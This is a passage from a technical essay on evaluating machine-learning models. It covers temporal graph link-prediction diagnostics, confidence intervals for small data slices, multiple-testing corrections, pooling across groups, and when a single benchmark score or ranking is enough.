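Most of this follows from the way the categories are defined. At the cutoff, EdgeBank's memory contains every Historical and Overlap edge and no Inductive ones. By the end of the record, it contains all three kinds. Suppose 70 percent of the true events are repeats throughout the test, and tied candidates share their average rank. EdgeBank's average ranks would then be:

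| Candidate | Just after the cutoff | At the end of the record |
|---|---|---|
| True event | 2.45 | 2.95 |
| Historical Edge | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| Overlap Edge | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| Inductive Edge | 3.85 | 2.35 |

These figures reproduce the reported pattern. The true event ranks half a place lower, although EdgeBank still identifies the same share of true events. A test with Inductive negatives also gets harder for EdgeBank over time, so EdgeBank's AUC depends partly on the length of the test.

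The neural models' results are harder to interpret. These models also receive new events as input after the cutoff, so Inductive edges should become more familiar to them. But their parameters stop changing at the cutoff, and their earlier ranks come from events they trained on, so some of the change could be the usual gap between training and test results. An evaluator could check this by keeping the trained model and sorting the edges again with a false cutoff halfway through the training period. If the newly labelled Inductive edges started to catch up from that point, the labels would be enough to explain the change.

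The plots also show a difference between TGN and DyRep that a single AUC would hide. On the student messages, TGN ranked Historical destinations clearly below Inductive ones during the test, while DyRep ranked the two about the same. TGN was therefore better at recognising people who had stopped writing. This may be because TGN combined its stored summary of a node with recent information from the network, while the version of DyRep in these experiments used its summary directly, which Romero and colleagues note can be out of date. They didn't test this explanation. On LastFM, TGN separated Inductive destinations from the others more consistently than DyRep, but its overall test results were not clearly better.

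Both neural models did worst at ranking the student messages just before the cutoff, around the holiday. This is a reason to examine quiet periods separately, but the lines alone can't show whether the holiday made messages harder to predict or whether there were too few messages for a reliable average.

### Uncertainty

The average-rank lines have no error bands. The student messages cover 196 days, so each of the 50 periods lasts about four days, and a period during a holiday may contain few messages. Many of those messages may also come from the same conversations.

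*Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?* (Yu and Ha, 2026) calculates confidence intervals with a method that would suit these plots. It divides the test into blocks of 128 consecutive predictions. It then draws blocks at random with replacement and recalculates the result, 5,000 times over, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing whole blocks keeps related events together, so the interval is usually wider than one from drawing single events and reflects the uncertainty better. In a plot of average rank, the blocks would have to be short enough for each period to contain several of them.

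Yu and Ha applied the method to individual predictions by TGN, DyGFormer and two other neural models. They compared each model with LiFTER, a predictor they restricted to a few simple kinds of evidence, such as how regularly a pair had interacted and which items a user chose last. The neural model was right and LiFTER wrong in 10 to 13 percent of predictions on LastFM and 3 to 6 percent on Wikipedia.

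They plotted these cases as circles, sorted by how many kinds of evidence were available for one candidate but not for the other. Each circle's color shows the share of predictions that only the neural model got right, and its area shows the group's share of test predictions. Readers can see whether a striking color comes from a large group or a tiny one, which the plot of failed Wikipedia edits doesn't show.

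The neural models' advantage was concentrated where the two candidates had similar evidence. On LastFM, the neural models alone were right in 11 to 15 percent of predictions where the candidates differed in at most one kind of evidence, compared with 4 to 6 percent where the candidates differed in three or more. The share was higher for candidates with similar evidence in all 48 combinations of dataset, model and training run.

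The same color can have different explanations, because the share of cases that only the neural model gets right is LiFTER's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the neural model corrects. On LastFM with genuine historical negatives, the neural models corrected about the same share of LiFTER's errors in both groups (38 and 35 percent). The groups differed because LiFTER's error rate was 34 percent on similar candidates and 14 percent on the others. On Reddit, LiFTER's error rate was lower on similar candidates (32 percent, against 53 percent on the others), but the neural models corrected a larger share of those errors (32 percent against 7).

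### Crowded plots

Plots that show every edge become unreadable on large networks. LastFM has 154,993 edges, so on a screen 1,000 pixels high, about 155 of them would share each row of pixels. Where dots overlap, the reader sees only the color drawn last.

Sampling reduces the crowding but can change the picture. *Live Graph Lab* (2023) plots a random 2 million of the 124 million edges in a network of digital collectible transactions. If a sample of that size picked single events, an edge with two events would keep both only about once in 3,800 cases, and nearly all such edges still in the plot would look like one-off contacts. Choosing edges at random and keeping all their events avoids this. *Temporal Graph Analysis with TGX* (2024), which presents software for drawing these plots, warns that both sampling and grouping events into time steps change how an edge traffic plot looks.

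### Testing a cause

*Building the Foundations of Temporal Graph Learning* (Rabbany, 2025) describes the group's visualizations as useful for "hypothesis generation and error analysis". It is sensible to use all the plots here only for those purposes. For example, failures at the start of rows suggest that models do badly because they lack history, but new pages and new pairs may also differ from established ones in other ways.

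To test such an explanation, an evaluator has to change the suspected cause and run the model again. For example, the evaluator could delete the past events of established pages and check whether TGN then ranks edits to those pages as badly as edits to new pages.

Yu and Ha ran a deletion test on LiFTER. For each of 512 predictions per dataset and training run, they identified the most important kind of evidence and deleted the past event that contributed most to the score through it. As a control, they deleted a random past event of similar age. On LastFM, the targeted deletion lowered average precision by 9.6 points and the random one by 0.4. On MOOC, the drops were 13.4 and 1.5 points.

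On Reddit, the targeted deletion changed individual scores more than the random one but caused no loss of average precision. An event can therefore have a large effect on a score without affecting how well the model ranks candidates overall. The experiment shows only what LiFTER relies on. Yu and Ha caution that a simple predictor that reproduces some of a neural model's successes may not work the same way internally, so TGN or DyRep would need their own deletion tests.

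## Choosing slices and avoiding false findings

Dividing a test set into slices leaves fewer instances in each, so a slice's score is less certain than the overall score. Checking more slices also makes it more likely that a striking result will appear by chance, so an evaluator who isn't careful can report weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

### What small slices cost

A model's accuracy on a sample differs from its accuracy on all similar cases partly by luck. For independent instances, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

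margin = 1.96 × √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of instances]

For a model with 80 percent accuracy, this gives:

| Instances in the slice | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±15.7 |
| 100 | ±7.8 |
| 250 | ±5.0 |
| 2,500 | ±1.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many instances, and combining properties quickly shrinks the number of instances in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the sample by age, race and gender produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

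Some metrics use only part of a slice, so a slice that looks large can still give an imprecise estimate. If 25 of a slice's 500 patients are ill, the share of ill patients that a model detects is based on only those 25. If that share is 80 percent, the margin of error is 16 points.

### What many slices cost

A significance test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no true difference. With 20 independent slices and no true differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

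The worst slice also looks worse than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent on each of 20 slices, with 100 instances per slice. The lowest of the 20 measured scores will be about 72.5 percent on average, and the gap between the highest and lowest will be about 15 points. On new data, the lowest-scoring slice would score around 80 percent. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, and it affects any result picked for being extreme. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), it is most severe when many candidates are close together.

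Summary measures of unfairness have the same fault. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst groups, and found that all six overstate the true differences. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the error:

expected variance of the observed scores = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

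If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent in each of 100 groups of 50 people, its observed group scores would still have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A model tested on 40 languages can therefore look less fair than one tested on 15 age groups, even if neither model's true accuracy differs between groups.

Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the estimate, but the *bootstrap*, a common way to calculate the estimate's uncertainty, brings the problem back. The bootstrap resamples the data with replacement, as Yu and Ha did with blocks of predictions, and each new sample adds sampling noise to data that already contain some. In simulations with no true differences, bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. After Lum and colleagues also subtracted the added noise, the intervals contained zero more than 99 percent of the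 time.

They then tested a model that predicts high incomes from US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and age in the share of high earners the model identified, but the corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the model treated the groups equally, because the smallest age group had about 15 people, or 0.1 percent of the test set.

### Comparing two models on the same instances

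A comparison between two models can be much more precise than either model's own score, because both models find many of the same instances easy or hard. Suppose A and B answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 40 | 820 |
| A wrong | 20 | 160 | 180 |

Model A leads by 2 points. Treating the two scores as results from separate tests gives a margin of error of ±3.4 points, so the lead could easily be luck. A *paired* comparison uses the difference on each question, which is zero for the 940 questions where the models agree. This reduces the margin to ±1.5 points, making the lead statistically significant. Separate tests would need about five times as many questions to reach that precision.

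*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors. The size of the reduction depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. If A and B made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 308 questions, and pairing would not reduce the variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two models, so that a single test can check whether any of them differ.

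Pairing helps show whether model A beats model B among women, because both models are tested on the same people. This makes a changed ranking on a small slice easier to establish than either model's exact score there. Pairing can't help compare one model's accuracy on men with its accuracy on women, because these are different people.

### Naming, correcting and confirming

The simplest way to guard against false alarms is to choose a few slices before looking at any results. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test stated hypotheses, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory, because a confirmatory one has to account for every other factor that could affect performance.

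The next step is to correct for the number of tests. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 slices. The p-value for each slice is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Five of the p-values are below 0.05:

| Slice, by p-value | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2nd | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
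| 3rd | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4th | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5th | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and flags only the first slice. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives the slice in position k a limit of 0.05 × k/20, finds the last slice within its limit, and flags that slice and all those before it. Here it flags three. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains that this method limits the expected share of flags that are false. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if no group truly differs, every flag is false, so the method then limits the chance of any flag at all. In that case, it would reduce the 64 percent to no more than 5.

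A correction for multiple testing should count every comparison the evaluator made, including those they didn't report. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, therefore corrects across every pair of models, and across every slice if the user has defined any.

The choice of correction for multiple testing should depend on which mistake is worse. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider wrongly flagging a group less serious than wrongly certifying that a model works well for it. They tested COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, on 58 overlapping groups defined by race, gender and age, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups in which the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk was more than 5 percentage points above the average, and capped the expected share of false flags at 10 percent. To certify groups,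 they use stricter bounds that are likely to hold for all groups at once.

The last step is to measure the flagged slices on new data. The new score avoids the winner's curse because the new data played no part in choosing the slice. If new data aren't available, the evaluator can search one half of the test set and confirm on the other, but halving a slice of 2,500 instances raises its margin of error from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Statistical corrections can replace the second sample, but not perfectly. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), which concerns patient groups found by searching clinical trial results, describes a correction that removes most but not all of the exaggeration.

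### Pooling information across small groups

None of these steps makes a group of six patients any larger. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people most at risk. Another option is to combine a group's own score with information from the other groups. One formula, which Herlihy and colleagues use as a point of comparison, is:

estimate = overall score + w × (group's score − overall score)

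w = true variance between groups ÷ (true variance between groups + group's squared standard error)

Suppose the overall accuracy is 80 percent, true group accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one group scores 60 percent. If the group has 25 people, its standard error is about 8 points, so the weight on its own score, w, is 25 ÷ (25 + 64), or 0.28, and its estimated accuracy is 74 percent. With 2,500 people, w is 0.98 and the estimate stays close to 60 percent.

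The *structured regression* of Herlihy and colleagues also uses similarities between groups. It predicts a group's score from a baseline, an effect for each age band, race and gender, an extra effect for the exact combination, and averages of clinical features such as past hospital visits. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on all patients over 80, all Hispanic patients and all women. The method gives larger groups more weight and penalizes large effects, so an effect stays at zero unless the data support it. As the penalty increases from zero, the estimates move from each group's raw score toward a single score for all groups. The researchers chose the penalty that best predicted data left out of the fit.

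To test the method, they trained a model to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated its results on 73,988 other admissions as the truth, then drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared each method's estimates for the 32 groups with those results. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than raw scores on six metrics. The researchers call the improvement "particularly dramatic" for groups of 25 or fewer, but show it only in charts. Structured regression also gave confidence intervals up to 20 percent narrower than the standard ones, and these still contained the true value about as often as they should. The simple formula above was nearly as accurate, so most of the gain seems to come from pulling noisy scores towards the average rather than from the extra detail.

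Pooling can make weak slices harder to find. If the model's true accuracy for the 25 people in the example is 60 percent, the pooled estimate will usually be too high. Evaluators should show the raw score and the group size next to the pooled estimate.

### Events that share nodes

The margins so far assume that instances are independent. Herlihy and colleagues also studied five companies' transcriptions of 4,282 speech recordings, which came from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that particular combinations of race and gender had an effect beyond the separate effects of each. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's results first, although race and gender each still mattered.

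Events in a network have the same problem. Like e-mails in one thread, messages from one employee are related, because they reflect one person's habits. When every sender has the same number of events, a standard approximation is:

effective number of events = number of events ÷ [1 + (events per sender − 1) × correlation]

Here the correlation is between the model's results on two events from the same sender. With 1,000 events from 20 senders and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 5.9, or about 170. At 80 percent accuracy, the margin of error grows from 2.5 to 6 points. Understated margins are common outside networks too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

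The remedy is to resample whole groups of related instances. That paper resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. In a network, an evaluator can resample nodes. If the test has 100 senders, the evaluator draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a sender is drawn, all of its events and their negatives enter the new sample. The evaluator then calculates the confidence interval as in any other bootstrap. To compare two models, the evaluator must use the same draws for both so that the comparison stays paired.

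Each event also has a receiver, and drawing only senders ignores the similarity between messages to the same person. A more cautious version draws senders and receivers separately, then weights each event by the number of times its sender was drawn multiplied by the number of times its receiver was drawn.

Resampling nodes shows how much the result depends on who was in the test, but it doesn't account for events that affect everyone at once, such as a holiday. To see how much the result depends on when the test took place, the evaluator can resample blocks of time, as Yu and Ha did. The blocks should be longer than a typical conversation, but there must be enough of them to resample. If the two intervals differ, the wider one is safer to report. Neither method gives a reliable interval for a slice as small as Enron's three newcomers, so it is better to report each person's result.

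The same dependence can spoil a confirmation sample. If an evaluator splits events at random, messages from one thread end up in both halves, and the second half partly repeats the first. Splitting by node or by period avoids this.

### Slices chosen by people

People who know how a system works in practice can name slices that matter before anyone sees a score. Bank staff might name dormant accounts, and hospital staff might name patients transferred from elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues note that developers know their system's parts and intended uses, while outsiders have more credibility and may spot groups the developers overlooked.

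Skin tone and hairstyle are visible, so they are much easier to record from a photograph than race and gender, which are social categories. Guessing race or gender from a photograph can be inaccurate and offensive. However, grouping results by skin tone or hairstyle doesn't measure how performance differs by race or gender.

The evaluator also has to decide how to handle other factors that affect results. The US standards agency NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but warned that the cause might be a difference between the groups in the time between photos. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such a factor. Using data that match real conditions shows what users experience but leaves the causes mixed together. Holding the factor constant makes the comparison cleaner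 but can hide a problem. For example, poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, which a test in good light would miss. Testing a range of values for every group is the most informative option, but it is expensive. Four groups, three kinds of lighting and two poses already make 24 slices.

### Slices found by algorithms

People can only name slices they think of, so researchers have built algorithms that search for weak ones. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) describes one for data with recorded properties. It searches combinations of up to four properties, such as unmarried women in a certain age range, and calculates how far each slice's AUC falls below the overall AUC. It favours large slices with a good balance of positives and negatives. An extra property counts only if the resulting slice scores higher than every broader version of it. The algorithm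 then uses data kept out of the search to compare each slice it found with 1,000 random sets of the same size and balance, and corrects for the number of slices tested.

These safeguards made a big difference on the census income data. A plain search for the lowest AUC returned five slices averaging 27 people, barely above the minimum of 20. Their AUC averaged 0.92 below the overall figure, so it was close to 0. Only about 4 percent of the people in these slices were negatives, roughly one per slice, so a single badly ranked person had produced each result. None of the five slices passed the significance test. With the safeguards, 77 of 100 slices passed. The top five averaged 6,492 people, more than half of the search data, and their AUC was only 0.06 below the overall figure. On a credit-approval dataset with 690 people, no slice passed.

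Siegl and colleagues also planted a weakness by reversing the model's scores for 54 people, which lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The full method ranked this slice at the top when it searched by AUC. When it searched by the precision-recall area or by a third measure, none of its top ten slices overlapped much with the planted one. A search that finds no weak slices is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

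Images often have few recorded properties. The Domino algorithm uses a separate, general-purpose model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then groups images that look alike and get similar predictions. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They formed 15 slices on one set of about 22,000 images and measured the model's accuracy on another. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent across these slices, compared with 80 to 94 percent across slices defined by recorded properties such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 slices differed significantly from the rest of the data.

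The most extreme result is less informative than it looks. In the slice with 61 percent accuracy, the model detected 98 percent of enlarged hearts but correctly labeled only 2 percent of healthy ones, so it called nearly every image positive. The algorithm uses the model's predictions to form slices, and this slice consists mostly of positive predictions. The model's overall results imply that about 58 percent of its positive predictions are right, so 61 percent accuracy is unsurprising here. The slice's low AUC of 0.67 is also unsurprising, since its images all had similar scores.

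Other slices were more useful. In one that contained many patients with pacemakers, the model's accuracy was 76 percent. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that slice, and its balanced accuracy on 200 X-rays with separate labels for pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent. The gain is encouraging, but it is small and was measured on few images.

The slices also depended on the image model. When the researchers replaced the general-purpose model with a medical one, the gaps were about as large, but 4 of the 15 slices were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *CB-SLICE* that some of what such algorithms find is noise. They rank slices by how consistent the errors are and how similar the cases are, so that people can examine the most promising ones first. A person still has to work out what the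 cases in a slice have in common and confirm it on new data.

### Where the boundary falls

Even a slice named in advance needs a boundary, and moving it can change the result. Suppose a model gives these results by age:

| Age | People | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| 50–59 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 60–69 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| 70 and over | 200 | 160 | 80% |

If "older" means 50 and over, the model is 8 points less accurate for older people. If it means 60 and over, both groups score 85 percent. If it means 70 and over, the gap is 6 points. An evaluator who tries all three cutoffs and reports only the largest gap has still run three tests.

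The width of a slice also affects how strong a guarantee you can give. Cherian and Candès tested a method that gives a range for each prediction and aims to include the right answer 90 percent of the time. The inputs ran from 0 to 5, and they checked 1,275 input intervals at once. They could guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the method succeeded at least 83.0 percent of the time on every interval of width 2, but only 80.2 percent on every interval of width 1. Narrow slices can reveal problems that wide ones average away, but they contain less data, so a lower guarantee doesn't necessarily mean the method did worse on them.

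A boundary that already has a practical meaning, such as the age at which a screening programme starts, is easier to defend than one chosen from the results. Plotting the score against a property like age or the number of past events avoids the need to choose a boundary. If a single boundary is necessary, the evaluator can show that nearby ones give similar results.

### When the best possible model has a gap

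A gap in scores between groups can be real, precisely measured and confirmed on new data without being a fault in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that makes the best possible predictions for every group will generally score differently across groups if the groups' data differ.

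Suppose a model predicts illness from a scan that is either clear or unclear. In both groups, 5 percent of people with a clear scan and 60 percent of people with an unclear scan are ill. The best prediction is "healthy" for a clear scan, which is right 95 percent of the time, and "ill" for an unclear one, which is right 60 percent of the time.

| | Clear scans | Unclear scans | Accuracy of the best model |
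|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 88% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 60% | 74% |

The gap is 14 points, yet no model using only these scans could do better for either group. AUC also differs, at 0.83 for group 1 and 0.78 for group 2. To check whether the mix of cases explains a gap, the evaluator can reweight group 1 to match group 2's mix of scans, as when correcting for Simpson's paradox. Group 1 then also scores 74 percent, so the gap disappears. Pfohl and colleagues do this by reweighting the whole population to match each group in turn.

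Now suppose that only 45 percent of the people in group 2 with unclear scans are ill. The model still predicts "ill" for them, so its accuracy in group 2 is 65 percent. Reweighting explains 14 points of the 23-point gap and leaves 9. Comparing the predicted risks with the actual rates would reveal the cause, since the model gives these people a 60 percent risk and only 45 percent are ill. A model that knew each person's group would predict "healthy" for them and score 71 percent. So a better model could recover 6 of the 9 points, and the other 3 exist because group 2's unclear scans are harder to interpret.

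The most direct evidence of a defect is therefore that another model does better for the same group on new data. The other checks can miss a bad model. In the original example, a model that called every clear scan "ill" and every unclear one "healthy" would be right 12 percent of the time in group 1 and 26 percent in group 2. After reweighting, both groups would score 26 percent, so the model would pass the reweighting check despite being wrong most of the time. A model that gave everyone their group's average risk would pass the check of predicted risks, although it couldn't distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people within a group.

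Pfohl and colleagues applied these checks to two prediction tasks based on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. For predicting who earns more than $50,000, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between groups, and including each person's group as a model input helped only a little. For predicting who has public health insurance, those differences generally didn't explain the gaps, and including the group improved predictions for nearly every group.

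A gap that no model can close with the same data still matters, because people in group 2 get less reliable answers. The solution is better information, such as a second test for unclear scans, rather than more training. In networks, a better model probably can't close some of the gap between repeat contacts and first contacts, because two strangers have no shared history to learn from.

All these comparisons also assume that the data represent the people the model will serve. If a hospital records an illness only when a doctor orders a test, and doctors order fewer tests for group 2, some ill people will count as healthy. A model could then match the records perfectly in both groups and still miss more illness in group 2. The evaluator could not detect this difference from those records alone and would need outside evidence, such as results from a sample of patients who were all tested.

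## What to report, and when one number is enough

Many researchers prefer to compare models by a single score, and they have good reasons. Breaking results down takes time and space, and small slices of the data can produce false findings.

### The case for a single number

Anyone who can deploy only one model needs to rank the candidates. Two engineers reading the same table of 30 slice scores may choose different models, but they will agree on which total is higher. Even Burnell and colleagues, who want much more detailed reporting, grant that aggregate metrics show performance "at a glance" and make comparison simple.

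A single summary score also makes it harder for researchers to pick a favorable measure after they see the results. If a field has agreed to rank models by accuracy on one test set, the developers of a losing model can't search 50 slices for one where it wins and advertise that instead.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt points out that scores change a lot from one dataset to another, but the models' ranking often stays the same. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

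His main examples come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos widely used in image recognition research in the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) retested existing models on newly collected photos. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. In a version of the new test where scores fell by a point or less, none of the 13 leading models moved more than one place.

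In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could. It has 1,000 classes that differ from ImageNet's, and a program matched web images to them by caption, with no human labelling. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order on both. The designs span about a decade of research, so the result is weaker evidence about models with similar accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt also caution that stable rankings don't make the scores valid measures of what a model can do.

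*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, found the same contrast. Three language models served as judges and scored 1,602 runs by nine models. The judges ranked the runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955, where 1 is perfect. But two of the judges gave two models an average of at least 8 on the benchmark's scale, while the third gave no model an average that high. A buyer could use these scores to pick the best model, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough.

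### How far these arguments go

Ranking models requires weighting the slices, and every total score does this, even when nobody chose the weights. A benchmark can publish its weights. If a leaderboard also shows the slice scores next to the total, users who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

Researchers can choose slices in advance, just as they can choose an overall score. If they name eight slices before the test and report all eight, the developers of a losing model have little more opportunity to pick out a favorable result than they would with a single score.

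A ranking's stability needs checking, because rankings of language models are often unstable. Hardt himself writes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era don't extend to benchmarks that combine many language tasks. One reason is that ImageNet models had all trained on the same data, and *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when this is the case. Language models train on different and often secret data, so a weaker model may have trained more on material that resembles the test.

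Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect of this unequal practice on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models as released, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 24 percent of model pairs in opposite orders. When they first trained every model on the same practice data for each benchmark, the average τ rose to 0.76, and the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders fell to about 12 percent. One underlying factor then explained 86 percent of the variation in scores.

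This is good evidence for using a single ranking if the buyer plans to train the model further on a specific task. For a buyer who will use the model as released, the lower agreement applies. The study also covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The same researchers object to telling users to pick the benchmark closest to their needs, because developers can't build a separate model for every use and benchmarks with similar names may rank models differently. When the models were tested as released, their rankings on two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55. A user who needs a model for school mathematics should read a benchmark's questions, or test the models on some of the user's own questions, before relying on the benchmark's name.

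### When one number is enough

A single number is enough to choose between models when the test data has the same mix of cases as real use, all errors are equally harmful, and the models' ranking doesn't reverse in any subgroup or time period. A post office that wants software to read postcodes could nearly meet all three conditions. It can test the programs on a random sample of its own mail, and any misread digit sends a letter to the wrong place. It can also check that the more accurate program isn't worse at reading 4s or one region's mail.

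If the benchmark has the same mix of slices as the intended use, and every error does equal harm, the most accurate model will cause the least harm on average. Anyone who must use one model for everything should then choose it, even if another model does better on some slice. Such a reversal matters when the mix could change, or when the user could assign different models to different slices. Pooled AUC needs extra care, because a model can have a higher AUC than another on every slice and still have a lower pooled AUC.

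Researchers have to calculate the score for each slice to know that none reverses the models' ranking. So readers can safely rely on one number only if somebody has already calculated those scores.

Even then, the top-ranked program may not be good enough to use. In the *Gender Shades* study, for example, Microsoft's program ranked first for darker-skinned women but still misclassified about a fifth of them.

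### Four ways to combine slices

Suppose two e-mail programs suggest recipients for 1,000 messages. The percentages show how often the right person was among the suggestions, and bold marks the higher score under each method of combining the slices.

| Sender's time at the company | Messages | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a year | 700 | 92% | 90% |
| One month to a year | 200 | 84% | 80% |
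| Under a month | 100 | 60% | 76% |
| Weighted mean | | **87.2%** | 86.6% |
| Plain mean over slices | | 78.7% | **82.0%** |
| Worst slice | | 60% | **76%** |
| Average rank (1 is best) | | **1.33** | 1.67 |

The weighted mean gives every message equal weight, so groups that send more messages affect it more. It suits a company that wants to save as much staff time as possible.

The plain mean gives the three groups equal weight, so one message from a new employee counts seven times as much as one from a long-serving employee. The result also depends on how the staff are grouped. If the long-serving staff belonged to seven departments with identical scores, and each department were its own group, A would win on the plain mean.

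The worst-slice score ranks models only by how well they serve their worst-served group. B would still win if its accuracy for long-serving staff fell from 90 to 77 percent. This measure suits a safety requirement, such as a minimum detection rate for every group of patients, but a small sample distorts it more easily than the other measures.

Average rank gives every win equal weight, however narrow. A's 2-point lead among long-serving staff counts as much as B's 16-point lead among new staff. *MLBench* (2017) uses results from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests, to show how misleading this can be. In one contest, most teams had such similar AUCs that a tiny improvement could move a team up many places. The paper recommends looking at both rank and score.

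Any of these summaries is more useful if it also gives the point at which the decision changes. On the weighted mean, B overtakes A if new employees send more than about 13 percent of the messages and the other two groups stay in the same proportion to each other, or if a mistake does about 1.4 times as much harm to a new employee as to anyone else. A company that is about to hire many people can act on those figures more easily than on a 0.6-point difference.

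Average rank has a further weakness, because it depends on which other models are in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of models P, Q and R | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

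P and Q start with the same average rank, 1.89. Adding S changes P's average rank to 2.22 and leaves Q's at 1.89, so Q wins. The order of P, Q and R within each task stays the same, and S doesn't come first on any task.

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections applies here, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, and combines only the models' rankings on each task. No method that produces an overall ranking from any possible set of task rankings can meet all three of these reasonable requirements: if P ranks above Q on every task, P must rank above Q overall; the overall order of P and Q must not depend on how other models rank; and no single task may always determine the overall ranking.

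Mean scores avoid this problem because adding S doesn't change the other models' scores. But they depend on how far apart the scores are on each task. If someone replaces half of a task's correct answers with random ones, the better model should still score higher on that task, but its lead should be about half as large, so the task has less influence on the mean. When Zhang and Hardt made changes of this kind to the OpenLLM leaderboard, the ranking changed considerably.

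Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that use mean scores and eleven that use ranks. The more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more an irrelevant change could alter the final order. These results measure the largest change they could produce, not how often such changes happen in practice. They have released a Python package, BenchBench, that benchmark designers can use to run the check.

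One way to avoid the problem is to report very different tasks separately. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, ranks them separately for each task and amount of training data. It reports that on tabular data, decision-tree methods lead with plenty of training data, but a pretrained model leads on the smallest training sets. Engineers usually know how much data they have, so separate rankings are more useful to them than an average.

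### Two sets of guidelines

Burnell and colleagues make four recommendations for AI research in general:

1. Break results down by features that researchers expect, or have shown, to affect performance. Explain how any total combines them, and describe the exploratory analyses.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each instance with them.
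3. Publish every system's recorded result on every instance, separately for each run where possible.
4. Publish the test instances with their correct answers and labelled features.

Following the second recommendation can reveal weaknesses that a random collection of problems would miss. Burnell and colleagues cite a spatial-reasoning benchmark that varied the concept behind each problem. AI systems did much worse on problems about "boundary" than on problems about "top" or "bottom".

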